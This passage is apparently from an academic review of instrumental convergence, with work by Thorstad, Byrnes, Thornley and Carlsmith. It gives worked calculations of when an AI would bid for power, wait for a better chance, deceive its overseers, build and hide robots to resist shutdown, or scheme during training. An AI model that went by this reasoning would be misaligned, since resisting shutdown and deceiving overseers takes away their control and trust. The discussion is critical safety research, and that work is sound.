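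By contrast, an agent that wants as many clean rivers as possible always has more to gain. Thorstad suggests that such an agent would be less willing to make large sacrifices for further gains if its utility were bounded, meaning that it could never exceed some fixed limit. Suppose the agent can have 100 clean rivers for certain, or try to seize power and get 10,000 if it succeeds and none if it fails. If its utility is the number of rivers, it will try to seize power whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent. If its utility for x rivers is x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1, then 100 rivers are worth 0.5 and 10,000 are worth about 0.99. It will then try only if the chance of success is above about 50 per cent.

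Bounded utility doesn't make an agent safe if the agent is nearly certain to succeed. Tarsney's agents have bounded utility because they face only finitely many outcomes, and they still prefer absolute power when they have to give up little enough to get it.

Thorstad also suggests risk aversion, where the agent gives a gamble's better outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant. If the agent that counts rivers squared the probability of success, it would need a 10 per cent chance of getting 10,000 rivers, rather than 1 per cent, to take the gamble. But risk aversion makes no difference when a goal either succeeds or fails, because the agent would still take whichever option was more likely to succeed, however much it disliked risk. A 56 per cent chance of a clean river is better than a 48 per cent chance, even after both are squared.

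### Costly and risky bids for power

Tarsney's theorems mostly give the direction of an agent's preference and not its size. He thinks the most interesting calculation would be how likely an AI is to seek power when its chances are poor and failure is expensive. Such a calculation would need a well-motivated assumption about where its goals come from, which he doesn't have. For a single agent whose goal we know, however, the condition is simple. Let S be the value of a successful bid for power, F the value of a failed one, and B the value of the best alternative. If S is greater than F, the agent should make the bid when its probability of success is more than

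(B − F)/(S − F)

For the river agent deciding whether to disable its off switch, B was 0.48, S was 0.80 and F was 0, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the best alternative were worth 0.01, a chance of a little over 1 per cent would be enough.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expects the second situation to be typical. The commenter thinks AI systems will place almost no value on their best harmless alternatives, because their values will barely overlap with ours, and doubts that people will change this by committing in advance to share with them. If so, convergence is strong even for fairly weak systems. But restricting the class to long-horizon goals about the world doesn't imply that the overlap is small. Many people want clean rivers, so an agent with that goal could get much of what it wants by cooperating. It would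 have far more to lose by not cooperating than an agent that wanted every riverbed paved over.

The formula assumes that the agent judges its chances correctly. Carlsmith makes a similar assumption in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, where he considers only AIs that see a realistic chance of success and are reasonably good at estimating it. An overconfident agent might make a bid that was bad for its own goal, and that bid could do a lot of damage even if it failed.

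A long horizon also gives an agent a reason to wait. Suppose a bid for power would have a 30 per cent chance of success today and a 60 per cent chance in ten years. If the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent a year, the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so waiting gives it about a 54 per cent chance of success. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, waiting gives it only about a 21 per cent chance, so it should act now. The same goal can therefore lead to a decade of good behavior or an immediate attempt, depending on how often people replace their AI systems.

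Waiting makes an early catastrophe less likely but leaves more time for a later one. Cappelen and colleagues stress that they are considering failures over thousands of years, a period in which even nation-states pose a serious risk of causing human extinction. A patient agent would need only one worthwhile opportunity, and if the probability of one arising were just 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be about 86 per cent.

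### The timing problem

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes keeping one's present final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that it shouldn't. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Arguments for convergence appeal only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being means-irrational, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.

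In a critic's simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational.

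The natural objection is that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one. Southan and colleagues answer that abandoning a goal can't make someone fail to achieve it while they still have it, because the failure comes later, when the goal is no longer theirs. In the discussion under *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the critic replied that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, rather than in failing, and that Marian neglects those means on the first day.

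Another commenter traced the dispute to whether an agent judges future states by the goal it has now or by whatever goal it will have when it reaches them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already worked out the consequences of each in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, a chess-playing AI finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function to give every position a perfect score. If it judges the future by its later goals, it does best to rewrite the function. If it judges the future by its present goal and foresees how its later self would play, it leaves the function alone, because a player that rates every position as perfect will win fewer games. They also describe an agent that uses its present goal but fails to foresee how a change would affect its later choices. This agent is indifferent to such changes and might make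 a harmful one by accident.

Southan said the paper's point was that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, not that AI systems will do it, and denied that the paper was about agents that chase easy satisfaction. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and found it plausible that AI systems would have preferences that protect themselves. But that prediction would rest on an assumption about what the systems are like, and the original thesis was supposed to apply to any superintelligence, however alien.

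The restricted claim already makes an assumption of this sort. The river agent wants the river to be clean in year fifty whether or not it still cares by then. If it dropped the goal in year ten, it would stop helping, and the river would be more likely to be dirty. The agent therefore prefers to keep the goal, even if it has no special attachment to its own aims. Because it has this preference, whether giving up the goal would be irrational hardly matters for predicting what it will do.

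Another example from the discussion supports the paper's side better. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Southan counts no failures, since by Tuesday the goal isn't hers. This is reasonable if all she wanted was to live up to whatever goals she had at the time, just as a thirsty person might be as happy to lose the thirst as to have a drink. Southan suggested that an agent could even judge the future by its present goal and still regard the goal's failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer had that goal. A river agent like that would want the river to be clean only in futures where the agent still cared. Since an agent's mind is part of the world, one could call this a goal about the state of the world. Defenders of the restricted claim therefore need to specify goals about the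 world outside the agent's own mind.

Keeping a goal requires much less foresight than seeking power does. A commenter gave the example of an agent that wants paperclips and can choose between two actions. Both produce ten paperclips, but one also makes the agent want cakes instead. An agent that looks only at the next step has no reason to prefer either action. One that looks two steps ahead will usually avoid the change, because after it the agent would make fewer paperclips. It has no reason to avoid a new goal that would lead it to make just as many.

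Even so, an agent in the restricted class won't always protect its goal. Everitt and colleagues assume that changes to an agent's own code don't affect what it observes of the world, which would be false if people inspected AI systems and acted on what they found. Suppose the agent's overseers scrap any system that has the river goal, leaving the river with a 20 per cent chance of being clean. If the agent instead came to want whatever its overseers want, they would put it to work on pollution and the chance would be 40 per cent. The river agent would then do best to give up its goal.

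## Agents that also care about things other than outcomes

So far, the river agent has cared only about the river. A real system might also care about telling the truth or doing what its overseers ask, so it would belong only partly to the restricted class. Most people have a similar mix of goals, such as retiring comfortably in thirty years and not cheating a neighbour this afternoon.

Steven Byrnes, who had read Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting agents that care only about outcomes, defends this middle position. He thinks an AI that can invent important new technology will need preferences about the distant future, and he criticises people who hope to do without them. But he sees no reason why these must be its only preferences, since people invented rocket engines while having other kinds of preferences too.

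If Byrnes is right, the strength of instrumental convergence depends on how an agent weighs its different concerns. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want.

### Byrnes's distinction

An agent with preferences over future states compares courses of action by how the world would be after each one ended, typically long after. Byrnes puts all other preferences in a second category, including preferences about what happens along the way. He illustrates the difference with an example from an essay by Yudkowsky, in which a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza ends up on the table, but not if they enjoy making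 the waiter run back and forth.

Byrnes sketches an AI that gives every plan two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea "there will be lots of paperclips", which stands in for any outcome. The other measures how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI carries out the plan with the best combined score. An AI that only wanted people to end up in control could lock them away, gather as much power as possible and hand it over later. That plan would get a low second score because the humans wouldn't be in control in the meantime.

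Byrnes first called the second category "preferences over trajectories", where a trajectory is a whole history of the world. He meant the term to cover everything, even a rule against turning left right now, which ranks all histories containing that left turn below the rest. But readers found the term confusing. One objected that preferences over whole histories are still about consequences, and that Turner had found more power-seeking with goals over observation histories than with goals over states. Byrnes switched to "other kinds of preferences", which he considered equally correct and easier to understand.

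The objection still applies under the new label. Some preferences in Byrnes's second category, such as wanting the fish to return to the river before the reeds do, give an agent as much reason to seek power as any in the first, but others, such as a preference never to lie, do not.

Another commenter made a point much like Ofer's about action logs. An agent could care only about the contents of a logbook in 2050, and the logbook could record the agent's behavior until then. Byrnes replied that the answer depends on whether the agent can tamper with the logbook. If the agent can, it will forge the entries, which is ordinary outcome-seeking. If it can't, it has to behave well all along, and calling this a preference about 2050 is accurate but unhelpful.

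### Gaming a rule

Suppose an AI ranks histories in which its overseer presses the off switch and it turns off above histories in which she presses the switch and it stays on. It can avoid the lower-ranked histories by turning off when she presses the switch, or by making sure she never presses it. A commenter explained that the overseer wants her decision to cause the shutdown, but a ranking of histories requires only that the press and the shutdown occur together. Byrnes suggested that the ranking could also mark down histories in which the AI manipulates her. That would help only as far as the AI's idea of manipulation matches hers.

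The same difficulty affects "the humans will remain in control". Suppose the AI considers a million plans, and the thousand that would produce the most paperclips are all takeovers. If the AI wrongly judges that one in a hundred of these takeovers leaves humans in control, ten of them will score well on both paperclips and human control, and the AI will rank them highest. The more plans it considers, the more takeovers it will misjudge in this way.

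Byrnes thinks describing this as an agent fooling a detector is misleading. A woman who wants to save the rainforest has the concept in her own head, and she would refuse a machine that merely made her believe she had saved it. But he accepts that she and a colleague with the same aim would disagree about some very strange cases, and each would think the other was exploiting an error. He suggests that an AI could notice when a plan stretches its concepts and then reject the plan or ask a person. He considers it an open question how to make this reliable.

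Thorstad's simpler model of an agent that accepts correction is his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, ignoring the request makes the history worse. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Thorstad adds that his dog sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him, so an AI needn't share all our values to stop when warned of a catastrophe. It does need to give people's wishes enough weight, and how much is enough depends on how it trades them off against outcomes.

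### When a mixed agent deceives its overseers

Critics complained that Byrnes's sketch doesn't specify that trade-off. A small example shows how much depends on it. Suppose an agent assigns a value of V = 100 to a clean river and 0 to a dirty one. If it is honest with its overseers, the chance of a clean river is 50 per cent. If it deceives them, the chance is 80 per cent, but the agent loses C because it dislikes deceiving people. It deceives them when

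(0.80 − 0.50) × V > C

which is true whenever C is less than 30.

If C is a fixed penalty of 50, the agent is honest, but if it valued the river at 1,000, it would deceive to gain 300. The horizon matters too, because the agent may discount later outcomes. If it cares about the river's condition in fifty years, the original gain of 30 shrinks to about 18 at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year and to about 2.3 at 5 per cent. A mild dislike of deception, say C = 5, would keep the agent honest at the 5 per cent rate but not at the 1 per cent rate.

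Under a strict prohibition, the agent instead rejects every plan that involves deception and picks the best of those left, so V no longer matters. It might still choose a plan in which it says only true but misleading things, or one in which a contractor does the lying. Almost any plan also has some chance of misleading somebody, and an agent that rejected every such plan could do almost nothing, so the rule needs a threshold. If the agent accepts any step with up to a 1 per cent chance of deceiving someone, and the chances are independent, a project of 200 such steps has up to an 87 per cent chance of including at least one deception.

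In the third version, the agent wants as little deception as possible, by anyone, over all time. Suppose its overseers plan to replace it with a model that will deceive them three times, and the agent could prevent this with the same lie that helps the river. The lie subtracts C but prevents three deceptions that would subtract 3C, so its net value to the agent is 30 + 2C. The table gives the net value of lying under each version.

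| Size of C | Fixed cost for its own lie | Strict prohibition | Wish to minimise all deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +20, deceives | honest | +50, deceives |
| 50 | −20, honest | honest | +130, deceives |
| 1,000 | −970, honest | honest | +2,030, deceives |

In the last column, the more the agent hates deception, the more it gains by deceiving. Its hatred of deception is a long-horizon goal about outcomes, which gives it a second reason to seek power. An agent that wanted to minimise only its own lies could do so by shutting down, but it might still lie once to escape retraining that would make it a habitual liar. All these agents can fairly be described as hating deception, so we can't tell from that description whether to trust them.

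### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Byrnes would add a preference to an agent that cares about outcomes, whereas Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing some. In this proposal, a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). It appeals to Thornley partly because it is simple. The AI doesn't have to learn a complicated human idea such as control, and POST is meant to work even if the AI cares only about paperclips.

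"Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers one option if it always picks it over the other, and has no preference if it picks at random. Thornley's example is someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. Ordinary indifference would not be enough, because an agent that was exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one would prefer the long one as soon as the long one became slightly better. Under POST, the agent would still have no preference between them, however large the improvement.

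In practice, almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't pay to change the odds between things it has no preference between, just as a customer with no favourite flavour wouldn't bribe the ice-cream seller to rig a prize wheel. It follows that the agent never pays to change how long it is likely to run, a property Thornley calls Neutrality. Here is Thornley's example of an agent that wants paperclips:

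| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley expects nearly all resistance to leave the agent with less of what it wants for any given shutdown time, because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

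Such an agent can still invest for the long term. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the value of an action over the possible shutdown times and ignores how the action affects their probabilities. Suppose the agent can add $1 to a user's account now, or $3 one step later if it is still running. If a dollar counts equally at both possible shutdown times, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like a person who saves for old age while certain that nothing they do can change when they will die.

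A long horizon therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent resist shutdown. For the restricted claim to hold for shutdown, the agent must also prefer some longer lives to shorter ones. But POST removes only the resistance to shutdown, not the rest of instrumental convergence. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a POST robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic instead of risking a collision. Money and computing power also remain useful to it. A commenter worried that such an agent might secretly prepare to defeat people who got in its way by means other than shutdown. Thornley replied that secrecy would help the agent only if people would fight it without shutting it down, which seems unlikely when shutting it down is easy.

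### Objections to POST

Thornley concedes that these agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can either earn $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of early shutdown. If it keeps running, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work has an expected return of about $100 and theft about $3, but theft earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the POST agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good answer for a theft of $2, but not for a reckless act that does permanent damage before anyone can react.

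Resisting shutdown can also have benefits for an agent in some situations. An agent might build its factory on top of the off switch because that was the best site, though it wouldn't build over the switch if the switch were elsewhere. In a harder case, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of running for a long time and making $2, a 40 per cent chance of shutting down early with $2, and a 10 per cent chance of running for a long time and making $5. If it runs for a long time, it therefore makes $2.50 on average. Building a robot to resist shutdown in the profitable case raises the chance of making $5 to 40 per cent and the average for long runs to about $3.33. The agent makes $2 if it shuts down early, with or without the robot, so a POST agent builds the robot.

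Thornley doesn't expect this to matter much in practice, since POST agents won't pay to hide their robots merely to avoid an early shutdown. But it could matter more if people would dismantle any robot they saw. Only a hidden robot would then raise the average value of the long lives, so under Neutrality+ the agent would pay up to about 42 cents to hide it.

Thorstad's main objection is the loss in performance, which he calls a safety tax. He compares a POST agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he would be richer if he hadn't paid, whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had discussed a similar case, in which a shady character demands $10 to protect a car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST agent doesn't make this mistake, because it has no preference between a short life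 with one paperclip and a long life with two. But the people who use the agent do have such preferences, so the loss in performance leaves them worse off.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to satisfy POST in small grids where an agent collects coins. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and lets it reach a coin worth 4. A perfect POST agent presses the button half the time, so it collects 3 on average instead of the 4 it would get by always pressing. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the agent would average 501. Thorstad is right that the loss in coin value has no upper limit, though in this example it is always less than half of what the agent could have collected. The proportional loss is much larger in the theft example, where the agent gives up about 97 per cent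 of the expected money.

To train the agents, Cullen and colleagues reduced the reward for choosing a length that an agent had already chosen more than its share of the time. The agents couldn't remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy was to choose at random. On 200 grids they hadn't seen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. They collected about three quarters of the coin value available at their chosen length, which was 11 and 18 per cent more than conventionally trained agents did. A language model choosing between written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and took the best coin every time.

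These results suggest that the training method works on new examples of simple problems. They don't answer Thorstad's argument, because the measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins collected would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but an agent could score well on that measure only by preferring to run longer.

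### If we don't know what the agent dislikes

Tarsney's theorems assume that agents care only about final outcomes. At the end of the paper, he considers agents that might also like or dislike power-seeking itself. An agent could dislike it so much that it would refuse power whatever the benefit, so there would no longer be any kind of power that every agent was certain to choose. But Tarsney thinks agents might still be more likely than not to choose power. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no reason to think that it is more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. These possibilities cancel out, so the usefulness of power still makes agents more likely to choose it. Tarsney presents this symmetry as a natural assumption and says that a full treatment would need its own paper.

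The probability that an agent seeks power depends on how strongly it might like or dislike power for its own sake. Suppose power is worth 10 to the agent as a means, and the value it places on power for its own sake is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100. It will seek power if that value is above −10, which has a probability of 55 per cent. If the range is −1,000 to 1,000, the probability falls to 50.5 per cent. The agent is still slightly more likely to seek power than not, but this tendency is almost useless for prediction and is close to the even split that Turner found for random goals over action-observation histories.

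This kind of ignorance is reasonable for someone who doesn't know how a system was trained, but rarely for the system's makers. If they penalised power-seeking, and this lowered the first range to between −120 and 80, the probability of power-seeking would be 45 per cent. Tasks that reward gathering resources could raise the range instead. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have nearly random goals, and how training affects their preferences is a separate, empirical question.

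### Would the outcome-directed part take over?

An agent that starts out with mixed preferences might not keep them. According to one argument, when a capable agent reflects on its preferences, the ones about outcomes will gradually displace the others. An AI that wants more people to live has a reason to build successors that want the same, but an AI that only objects to committing murder itself has no reason to pass that objection on, because a successor's murders wouldn't be its own. A commenter who discussed this with Byrnes compared the second AI to someone who hates picking up insects, who may happily get somebody else to do it and might be glad to lose the disgust if it got in the way of something important.

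Another version concerns agents that act on one set of preferences in some situations and another in others. While acting on the first set, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself so that it always acts on that set. A related worry applies to POST agents, which have gaps in their preferences. A series of trades could leave such an agent paying for something it could have had for free, and it might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could protect itself equally well by making a plan and sticking to it.

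Reflection favours the outcome-directed part of an agent only if its other preferences don't apply to decisions about its own design. The squeezing-out argument assumes they don't, as the deception example shows. With C fixed at 50, the agent is honest because lying would gain it only 30. Now suppose it can delete its dislike of deception. It would then lie, and the river would be better off by 30. If it dislikes only the lies it is telling at the moment, it has no reason against the deletion and goes ahead. If it also holds itself responsible for lies that its changes would lead to, it counts 50 against the deletion and refuses.

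Byrnes thinks they can apply. A plan to stop caring about human control would fit "the humans will remain in control" very badly, so the AI would reject it, though it could still make the change by accident. People also have a notion of responsibility that works this way. Someone who builds a robot to kill a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot pulled the trigger. Byrnes isn't sure this notion would hold up under close examination.

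Byrnes also suggests giving an AI the wish that the world continuously keep some property, such as people being in control. The wish doesn't mention the AI, so it would pass easily to successors. But this brings back the problem in the last column of the deception table. If the AI wants people to be in control for as much of the future as possible, it might seize power for a week to prevent a coup that would last a century. To avoid this, the wish has to rule out taking control now, whatever that would prevent later, and building a successor that would take control. Byrnes presents his proposal as a direction for research, not a finished design, and two years after describing one way to pursue it, he said he had become somewhat more sceptical.

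An agent that revises itself many times could lose even a well-designed aversion to deception, and once it has deleted the aversion, it has no obvious reason to restore it. If each revision had an independent 1 per cent chance of removing the aversion, more than half of such agents would have lost it after 69 revisions.

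## Whether training would produce such goals

The restricted claim is a reason to worry about AI only if some capable systems will have long-horizon goals about the state of the world. Developers train a modern AI system by gradually adjusting the parameters of a neural network so that it scores better, and any goals it ends up with result from that process rather than being written in by developers. There are several arguments that training favours goals of the restricted kind. Most rely on an inference from what a system can do, or what its developers reward, to what it cares about, and critics mostly attack that inference.

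### Tasks, episodes and goals

People who discuss whether training would produce long-horizon goals often confuse three lengths of time. The length of a task is how long it takes to complete. An episode is the period over which a system in training earns its score. A goal's horizon is how far into the future the goal extends, and it may be longer or shorter than either the task or the episode. An AI that can run a year-long project does not necessarily care how things stand at the end of the year.

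Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a counterexample. Someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and has no idea how. She asks an AI for a plan and then, as events unfold, for each next step, and she rewards each answer according to how good it looks to her. Suppose the AI cares only about the reward for its current answer. If she can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to win her approval each time is to propose one that brings her closer to the billion. The project takes a year and a lot of foresight, but the AI never cares how the year ends. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a succession of agents, each with a very short horizon. If it were shut down in June, after receiving the reward for its current answer, it would lose nothing it cares about.

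The three lengths can come apart in the other direction too, as the last row of this table shows.

| System | Task | Episode | Horizon of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser that wants approval for its next step | a year | one step | one step |
| Trader that wants a high score for the month | a month | a month | a month |
| Problem-solver that wants a maths problem solved, however long it takes | five minutes | five minutes | no limit |

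Developers can also be wrong about how long their episodes are. They usually pick a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, but the relevant period is the one over which training pushes the system to care about consequences, and that can be longer. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If the developer treats each day as an episode, an agent trained with policy gradients, a common algorithm, learns to take the point, because that always raises the day's score by one. An agent trained with Q-learning, another common algorithm, sometimes learns to give the points away about 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm is supposed to ignore later days. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that came with each action,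 and generous days tended to follow other generous days, so giving had the higher average.

Selection between systems can have a similar effect. If a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, the procedure favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last.

### Training on longer tasks

The simplest argument for expecting training to produce long-horizon goals is that people will pay for AIs that have them. A company wants an AI that makes it profitable over the year. If training scores a system on the results of each action a month later, it directly penalizes the system for ignoring what happens during that month.

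A month is still very different from the whole future. As Carlsmith points out, no training process can punish a system for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. But the restricted claim doesn't require goals that extend that far, and for a fast system a month could be long enough. Carlsmith notes that a system wanting only a high score for the month would have an incentive to join any attempt to seize control of the scoring if the attempt would raise its score before the month ended.

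For projects lasting a year or more, this kind of training is impractical, because a developer can't wait a year for each score. One alternative is to build an agent out of trained components without training the whole agent on the year's results. Another is to score short stretches of work by someone's judgement of their long-term effects. If the judge is good enough, the system might score best by really pursuing long-term profit. The developer would then have deliberately created a beyond-episode goal, one about consequences that come too late for the score to reflect. Carlsmith worries that such judgements are too blunt to pick out the right goal. A manager might see that a decision will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to everyone else.

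Carlsmith thinks even safety training may encourage such goals. A developer that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. This example is weaker than the one about profit, because a system could learn to refuse without acquiring any goal about how many bombs go off in the world.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Suppose a developer trains a system to collect gold coins in a simulated world, in episodes of ten minutes. The goals "collect coins" and "collect coins within ten minutes" produce the same behavior, and so earn the same score, as long as the system never has to choose between coins now and coins later. Training therefore doesn't favor the second goal, and the first may be more natural to learn. Carlsmith compares this with people, some of whom discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their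 influence.

Even if a system learned a time limit, it might not measure that limit in clock time. A system trained on office tasks with a budget of 100 clicks could learn to care about what happens within 100 clicks, which might take a minute, or a month if the user keeps stepping away. Carlsmith takes this as a further reason to expect goals to extend past the end of the episode.

A goal's time horizon might also lengthen when the system reflects on what it wants. A system might do well enough in training with a muddle of coin-related habits and impulses, then try to put them in order and conclude that it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith is wary of this story. Plenty of thoughtful people go on pursuing short-term aims, and he suspects that AI safety researchers, many of whom care a great deal about the very long term, overestimate how natural it is to do so.

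On the other hand, training never directly rewards a beyond-episode goal, and it penalizes one whenever pursuing it lowers the score. Carlsmith imagines the maths system spending its five minutes on a letter urging humanity to solve the problem within a century. That might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but it would score very badly. Developers can also create such conflicts on purpose, for example by offering the coin collector one coin now or ten after the episode ends, and marking it down whenever it waits.

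This remedy is reliable only while the system doesn't understand that it is in training. A system that understands this and wants coins over all time might take the single coin so that nobody changes its goal. Carlsmith calls this "scheming", which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

Scheming suggests a second way for long-term goals to arise. A system with a slightly wrong short-term goal loses points. If it had a long-term goal, it would have a reason to do what training rewards and would score better, so training might lengthen the goal for that reason alone. Instrumental convergence would then help to explain why the system had a goal in the restricted class, as well as what it did with that goal. The objection is that training makes tiny changes and keeps those that raise the score immediately, and stretching a ten-minute horizon to eleven minutes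 would probably gain nothing. Carlsmith doubts that any tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to be with his family would make him devote himself to the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, because similar intuitions about the evolution of the eye have been wrong.

He put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation, and trained by the standard methods of 2023 on long and varied real-world tasks. Scheming in his sense requires a beyond-episode goal, so his probability for such a goal must be at least that high. He thought training on shorter tasks would lower the risk.

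### Skill and wanting

A more ambitious argument implies that the length of the episode hardly matters. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, held that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only a pattern of behavior. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A long task in an unpredictable world involves many obstacles that nobody could have planned for, and a system that switched to a new target at each one would never finish. A system that does finish must therefore keep returning to some target.

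Soares added that the goal a system ends up with may differ from the one it was trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. A system trained to finish projects might likewise come to want various things that were only correlated with finishing them during training. If its makers then tried to switch it off, they would be an obstacle to getting those things.

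When Soares wrote this, AI was poor at long tasks, and he thought this explained why language models didn't seem to want much. That explanation no longer applies. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reported that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. If Soares was right, systems should now show more persistent wanting than they did in 2023, so his idea has become easier to test.

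In the discussion of Soares's essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that it uses "want" in two senses. A system that is very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" may be just as good at answering the same question about Y. It wants X only in the sense that someone typed X and could type something else instead. The usual arguments about AI risk concern wants that people can't control or test. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans very well but does nothing to stop an opponent from turning over the board.

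Others replied that the answer depends on what counts as the system. A language model might have no goal of its own, while a program that keeps asking it "What should I do next to get X?" and carries out the answers pursues X as stubbornly as Soares describes. This concern is real, but it changes the problem, because the combined system's goal is in a text file that its owner can read and edit, at least until the system starts to treat editing as an obstacle to X.

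One commenter's reply matters most for the restricted claim. The commenter accepted that skill at long tasks involves some sort of want, but asked why it had to be a long-run one. Companies carry out ten-year plans through people like the bookkeeper who cares only about each month's figures. Soares's argument supports the idea that a system will keep pursuing a target despite obstacles, but it doesn't show that the target lies far in the future or that each part of the system has goals beyond its own task.

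### Avoiding self-defeating choices

Another argument starts from Omohundro's driver, who wastes fuel because his preferences among three cities are circular. A capable AI would presumably not have preferences like that. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if it can compare any two gambles, its preferences don't go in circles, and it meets two further technical conditions. Some people concluded that any sufficiently capable AI would be a maximiser, and that a maximiser has goals of the dangerous kind.

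Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that the second step fails, and Richard Ngo made much the same objection. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* takes up Shah's point about the twitching robot. The point also applies to the driver, who is getting what he wants if he likes driving in circles. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the reply to two premises: any behavior maximises some utility function, and not all behavior is directed at a goal. It follows that maximising a utility function isn't enough to make a system goal-directed.

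One could rule out the driver's excuse for going round in circles by requiring utility to depend only on where he ends up, which would make the circling a waste. But this assumes that the agent cares about outcomes, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a weaker conclusion, that the arguments still imply some pressure toward goals. This is partly right. A customer who keeps paying to swap pizzas back and forth has a reason to sort out their preferences, but only because they mind losing the money. The twitching robot loses nothing it cares about, so it has no reason to change. The wish to avoid self-defeating choices could therefore make a confused set of goals about the world consistent, but it couldn't produce the first such goal.

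### Reward, habit and imitation

Turner objects that the power-seeking theorems confuse a training signal with the agent's goal, and the same objection applies to the argument from longer tasks. When an action scores well, reinforcement learning changes the network so that the computation that led to it is more likely to run again in similar situations. The network doesn't need to have the reward as a goal, or even represent it. Suppose a developer trains a network to run the pumps on a farm and scores it on the harvest. The network may learn to open a valve whenever a sensor reads dry. This behavior helps produce a harvest four months later, but the network has no goal concerning the harvest.

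Turner's point doesn't guarantee harmless goals, since a network whose goal isn't reward may have some other goal, as Soares expected. Habits like the valve rule also tend to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader whose trained instincts work better than careful reasoning in the bond market but would fail in cryptocurrency. Pressure to be fast favours habits, while pressure to cope with new situations favours reasoning from goals to actions. Carlsmith expects AI systems around human level to do some of each, as people do.

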